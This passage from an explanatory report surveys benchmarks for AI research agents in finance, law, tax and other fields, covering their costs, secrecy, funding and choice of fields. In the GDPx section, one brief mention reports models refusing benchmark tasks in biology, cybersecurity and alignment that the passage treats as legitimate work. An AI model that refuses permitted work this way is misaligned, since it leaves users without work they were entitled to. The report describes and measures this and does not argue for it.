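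People miss inconsistencies too. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave three experienced loan reviewers sets of bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The reviewers didn't know that AI agents had changed the applicants' names, addresses and identification numbers, which left some numbers that didn't match. They raised a concern that pointed to an actual change in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). They did so for 39% of the files with an internal mismatch, but for only 6% of those where the mismatch was visible only by comparing the file with another.

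The study is very small, and its authors work with a company that sells fraud detection. The reviewers earned $25 or $30 for a job advertised as taking one to three hours, which allows about four minutes per file at most. They would surely have found more with more time. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a professional would have caught every planted error an agent missed, especially if seeing the error requires comparing two files.

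A better test would include some clean sets of files and report how often the agent flags a problem in flawed sets and in clean ones. Averaging its success rates on the two, as balanced accuracy does for a judge, would remove the advantage of flagging every set. *DeepFinance* includes a similar check within a single task. The Corliss files contain an email about warranty costs that might lead an analyst to lower the price, and the agent meets one criterion only if it makes no deduction.

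Test designers can also use files with real errors. *Finch*, a benchmark of finance and accounting work, contains 172 workflows taken from companies' actual emails and successive versions of their spreadsheets. Experts spent more than 700 hours working out what the tasks required, but no one has a complete list of the errors in the files, and the experts may have missed some that an agent would find.

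## Why specialist fields have few such benchmarks

In April 2026, Haque and colleagues wrote that no established benchmark tested deep-research agents on professional equity research. Finance now has at least nine benchmarks that grade finished work. The table below lists no more than three for any other specialist field, and none for medicine, engineering or policy.

### A count by field

A benchmark counts here if it grades a finished document that depends on research, takes all its tasks from one field and isn't a company's internal test. Broad collections such as GDPval and *DRACO* don't count, although they include some specialist tasks.

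Question-and-answer tests don't count either, even if professionals wrote them. Physicians, attorneys, bankers and insurance adjusters helped write the 100 tasks in Surge AI's GDP.pdf test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 30.7% on it, but its tasks require answers about a long PDF, not a deliverable. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes answers from artifacts such as documents and spreadsheets. It classes the Finance Agent benchmark as a test of answers and BankerToolBench as a test of artifacts.

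Finance also has FinRpt, which focuses on equity research reports, and FinResearchBench, which grades the logical structure of a report. *ICBCBench* (2026) comes from an industry consortium. In law, the AI company Harvey released Legal Agent Bench, and *Legal Research Bench* (2026) tests agents on long research assignments. ReportBench covers academic research, and ResearcherBench covers questions about AI research.

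| Field | Benchmarks | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 9 | FinRpt, FinResearchBench, FinResearchBench II, FinDeepResearch, Deep FinResearch Bench, RubricAtlas, ICBCBench, DeepFinance, BankerToolBench |
| Sciences | 3 | ReportBench, ResearcherBench, LitReview Arena |
| Law | 2 | Legal Agent Bench, Legal Research Bench |
| Tax | 1 | DAYJOB: Tax |
| Consulting | 1 | Deccan AI's consulting benchmark |
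| Medicine | 0 | |
| Engineering | 0 | |
| Policy | 0 | |

These are minimum counts, and the zeros are the least certain because they come from general surveys, not a search of each field's own literature. Xu and colleagues list six health benchmarks, including MedAgentBench and MedScribe, though none obviously tests researched reports. Luan and colleagues also mention specialised evaluations of medical agents.

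Agent benchmarks in general show the same imbalance. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* describes a study that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to match examples from agent benchmarks to the activities and skills that jobs require. The benchmarks largely measured software engineering.

### What 100 tasks might cost

Expert time is the most obvious obstacle. Wang and colleagues spent over 1,500 hours building LiveResearchBench, or about 15 hours for each of its 100 tasks. GPT-5 drafted the checklists, but people still had to interview users, write the questions, remove ambiguities and check every item. DeepResearch Bench II, which takes its criteria from published articles, needed over 400 hours of expert review, or about three hours per task.

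*DRACO*'s experts took 45 to 60 minutes to draft a rubric with a language model's help, not counting the later rounds of review and revision.

Grading can take even longer. In their early work, Haque and colleagues found that an annotator needed tens of hours to grade one investment report. To check their LLM judge, they had eight experts grade 32 reports, with at least two experts per report. Even at ten hours per grading, that would take at least 640 hours.

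The estimate below is for 100 tasks. It assumes that experts cost $100 an hour, that building a task takes as long as it did for LiveResearchBench, and that a professional needs seven hours to complete one, as in GDPval:

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write and check the tasks and criteria | 15 hours per task | 1,500 | $150,000 |
| Have a professional complete every task | 7 hours per task | 700 | $70,000 |
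| Check the LLM judge | 2 experts grade 4 reports on each of 20 tasks, at 20 hours per report | 3,200 | $320,000 |
| **Total** | | 5,400 | $540,000 |

The total depends heavily on how long it takes to grade a report. If two hours were enough, it would fall to $252,000. Running the agents costs much less. At $7 per task, roughly what GPT-6 Astra cost on DeepFinance, testing ten agents once each would cost $7,000.

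A university group would struggle to find half a million dollars for a benchmark, but many companies could afford it. Chen and colleagues estimate that developing their Thomson model cost about $40 million in total, and that the final training run for the large version cost less than $450,000. A careful benchmark could therefore cost more than that run.

Stronger models also make it harder to write useful tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that it takes expertise to write a finance or cybersecurity task that today's best models fail for the right reasons. Anyone can make a task harder by leaving out information the agent needs, but such a task does little to measure professional ability.

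Finance has nine benchmarks, while policy may have none. Cost alone doesn't explain the difference, since financial analysts aren't cheap either. Finance probably benefits from its public records. Listed companies publish accounts in standard formats, analysts' reports tend to answer similar questions, and later results show whether a forecast was right. A recommendation on housing policy is much harder to check, even years later.

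### Work that clients keep private

Professionals do much of their best work for clients who don't want it published. Investment banks, for example, usually restrict their research to clients. Haque and colleagues work at JPMorganChase, but they used analyst reports from a paid Yahoo Finance subscription so that other researchers could repeat the study. Their human baseline is therefore research that any subscriber can read, which may differ from what a bank's clients receive.

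Removing names only partly solves the problem, because the details an agent needs to search the public web can also identify the client. Suppose the cargo-bike company lets test designers use its request and files. If they keep the real country and product, a competitor may recognise the company, but if they invent a country, the agent can't look up its import duty.

To protect its users, Perplexity let no human analyst see the original queries behind *DRACO*, so no reviewer could compare a finished task with what the user had asked.

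### Disagreement, old answers and local rules

Even when the material is public, experts have to agree on what a good answer contains. This is easier for a tax calculation than for advice on whether to change the tax. Benchmark designers often respond to disagreement by narrowing or dropping the question, as Perplexity did when it kept only tasks on which experts would agree. For LiveResearchBench, a second group of experts reviewed the first group's judgements, and a third group settled the remaining conflicts. These extra reviews add to the cost.

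Fields with more disputed questions therefore have fewer tasks, or tasks that represent the work poorly. A policy benchmark could grade how well a report argues for its position instead of requiring a particular conclusion. But automatic judges are much less reliable at assessing reasoning than at checking whether a report contains a given fact, so experts would probably have to do more of the grading.

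Answers also go out of date. Suppose each task's rubric contains 15 facts, and each fact has a 2% chance of changing within a year. If the changes are independent, the share of tasks with at least one outdated fact after a year is

$$1 - 0.98^{15} \approx 26\%$$

After two years, it is 45%. Wang and colleagues keep their questions current by including a date placeholder and replacing it with the test date. Their checklists also remain usable over time, because many items require only that certain information be present, such as the size of a market in 2024 and 2025. A report can pass such an item with the wrong figures, so a separate check is needed to catch the error.

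The opposite approach is to set a date for each question and show the agent only what was available by then. *FinanceHarness* (2026) notes that most deep-research benchmarks instead use the live web or one snapshot for all questions. A fixed date is useful for testing forecasts, but a test based on last year's law doesn't show whether an agent can find current law.

Rules also vary between countries. The two-out-of-five-years test for Anna's condo applies only to American homeowners, so a French tax benchmark would need its own questions, experts and updates. Financial benchmarks are easier to extend to other countries, because revenue and profit mean roughly the same thing in most markets. FinDeepResearch covers eight markets, although it averages only eight companies in each.

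### Whether to publish the tasks

Once experts have built a benchmark, they have to decide who can see it. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders check the answers, but it also lets developers train on the tasks and agents find them during a test.

Patwardhan and colleagues compromised by publishing the requests and reference files for 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks, along with an automated grading service. Finance Agent also has a private test set. *FinNextAssist* (2026), a paper on a financial research agent, could therefore report the agent's accuracy only on the public part.

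Keeping benchmarks secret is risky because they contain more errors than their users tend to assume. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used coding test, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Specialist reports are harder to check than code, so their benchmarks could easily have similar problems. Readers can spot the tenfold error in Deccan AI's manufacturing task only because the paper prints the solution.

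An independent organisation could hold the private tasks and let outside experts inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement. That would allow some checks without publishing all the tasks, but someone would have to pay those experts too.

### Who pays

Three companies built the tax and consulting benchmarks in the count and one of the two law benchmarks. Surge AI and Deccan AI supply data for AI development, and Harvey sells AI to lawyers. All three have money, access to experts and a reason to show customers that they understand the work.

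The amount of money spent in a field helps explain whether it gets benchmarks. *Extending Legal Agent Bench to M&A Due Diligence* (Pereyra, 2026), which covers Harvey's extension of its benchmark to the legal checks made before a company is bought, estimates that these checks cost $50 billion to $200 billion a year. Spending on that scale will attract benchmark builders. A small charity or a town council also needs reliable research, but few companies can expect to recover the cost of testing it.

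A company that sells expert labour benefits if models score badly, and a company that sells agents benefits if its agent wins. Both can report every result honestly and still choose tasks that favour their interests. Harvey at least made its original benchmark open-source, so competitors can run it.

#### Thomson Reuters's internal test

Thomson Reuters sells legal and tax information and owns a news agency, so it has specialist content and staff that a university would find hard to match. Its internal deep-research test has 53 queries on law, 48 on tax and 100 on journalism. Chen and colleagues generated the queries synthetically to avoid exposing customers' questions, so it is unclear how closely the test resembles what customers ask.

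The company's own model didn't win:

| Deep-research test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Thomson | Qwen3.5, the model Thomson started from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90.8 | 88.9 | 87.3 |
| Tax | 85.8 | 82.4 | 78.7 |
| Journalism | 82.3 | 80.9 | 77.2 |

This is good evidence that the researchers didn't design the test just to make Thomson look best. But outsiders can't check whether the expected answers are correct or whether Thomson's training data resembled the test queries. If scores on individual queries have a standard deviation of 20 points, each average over the 53 legal queries has a standard error of about 2.7 points. Thomson's 1.6-point gain over Qwen on legal research could then be due to the choice of queries.

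Thomson outscored Opus 4.8, 89.2 to 85.4, on a separate set of legal questions from real human interactions. A buyer who saw only the synthetic research test might choose Opus instead.

#### Halluminate's private deals

In August 2026, Halluminate released a benchmark of 88 problems from the due diligence that precedes buying a company, using anonymised data from real private transactions. Finance professionals who work on such deals wrote and reviewed the problems. An agent may need hundreds of steps on a simulated desktop to solve one. This benchmark isn't in the count because it evaluates the whole process, not just a finished document.

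Few academic researchers could get material like this. For the same reason, outsiders can't compare the problems with the original deals to see whether anonymisation removed an important fact or introduced a contradiction.

Halluminate also sells AI developers environments for training models on finance work. A model trained there on tasks similar to the benchmark's could gain an advantage even if it had never seen the test problems. To judge how much that matters, readers would need to know which developers are customers and how closely the training tasks resemble the test.

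#### Evaluators and buyers

Some benchmarks come from organisations that neither train models nor supply the data. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The tasks imitate projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, chats, transcripts and data files. The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. But Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists just four scenarios, so the benchmark can't cover many specialist fields.

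Companies that buy agents probably have the strongest interest in an accurate test. They also have real assignments, old deliverables and managers who know what work they would accept. But a bank that builds a good private test gains an advantage in choosing agents. Publishing the test would help its competitors and might reveal confidential information about its clients.

### GDPx and the choice of fields

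The most ambitious attempt to cover specialist work with one test is *GDPx*, which the technology research firm SemiAnalysis released in early November 2026. Fourteen data companies helped build its 206 tasks in 11 fields. Three of them worked on chip design, two on materials science, and one each on biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, cybersecurity, hardware design, software engineering, AI alignment and AI systems that improve AI. GDPx tests agents in general and doesn't focus on research reports.

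At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. By 26 November, Kan and colleagues had tested newer models, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. If each of the 206 tasks is pass or fail and counts equally, the top score has a standard error of about 2.7 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Fable 5.2 could therefore be due to chance, but its score is twice that of GPT-6 Astra.

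Safety filters block some attempts at biology, cybersecurity and alignment tasks, which can lower a model's score even if it could have done the work. Kan and colleagues found weaker filters on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, although the newer model itself refused some tasks that the old filters would have blocked. They also publish a second ranking that leaves out biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Someone tracking ability might prefer that ranking, but a company that wants to use an agent for biology should look at the full ranking, because it needs an agent that won't refuse the work.

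When GDPx launched, nearly every model scored exactly 0 in finance and law, where the benchmark gives no partial credit by default. But in tests by Chen and colleagues, Opus 4.8 scored 86.9% on Harvey's Legal Agent Bench. The two benchmarks' tasks and scoring differ too much for either result to show how well AI does legal work in general.

A field also has only about 19 tasks on average. An agent that completes 10% of such tasks would still fail all 19 about 14% of the time. Critics also objected to the small number of tasks and to uneven test conditions, according to Le Fil IA's *Aucun agent IA ne dépasse 12 % sur le nouveau benchmark* (2026), an AI-written summary of news coverage.

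#### Expected revenue or share of the economy

Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect advanced AI to earn the most money. They believe that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from work that justifies paying for the strongest models, and that many ordinary tasks don't justify that expense. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. GDPval instead chose sectors by their share of GDP.

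Kan and colleagues' argument is reasonable for tracking the most capable models. A test of routine work may soon stop separating the best models, and a developer has little reason to buy an expensive model for work that a cheap one does well. But their choice of fields relies on a forecast of where the money will be, and it directs testing toward areas that already attract investment.

GDPval's approach is better for estimating how much existing work AI could do, but it can miss small professions that matter a great deal without making up much of GDP. Neither approach gives much weight to the harm a bad report could do, though that harm would be a good reason to test policy advice or medical reviews.

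### Using published expert work

Extracting criteria from published reports is probably the cheapest way to cover more fields. RubricAtlas and DeepResearch Bench II do this, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a version for creating training tasks. The LongCat team generates a question and criteria from an openly licensed review article. Software then searches for pages other than the article that support each factual criterion. The team revises or drops criteria that lack full support, so that no task depends on a fact found in only one article.

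With three hours of expert review per task, as in DeepResearch Bench II, building 100 tasks would cost $30,000 instead of $150,000. The articles could also serve as the human deliverables, which would save another $70,000. But checking the judge would cost $320,000 if each report took 20 hours to grade, so the total would fall by about a third, from $540,000 to $350,000. If grading took two hours, the total would fall by three quarters, from $252,000 to $62,000. Faster grading that experts still trust could therefore save more than generating the criteria automatically.

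This approach could help most in medicine and the sciences, where experts publish many review articles. It also looks promising in policy, because governments and public auditors publish detailed analyses. The criteria would still reflect each author's interests, though using several reports on the same question would reduce this problem. Some criteria would also go out of date.

Benchmarks are harder to build for consulting because work such as a market-entry memo usually stays with the client. For a company considering the cargo-bike market, a published study could supply good grading criteria on sales, prices and import duty. But it wouldn't contain the company's shipping costs or its board's decision not to lease premises abroad, and a recommendation that ignored either could be useless.
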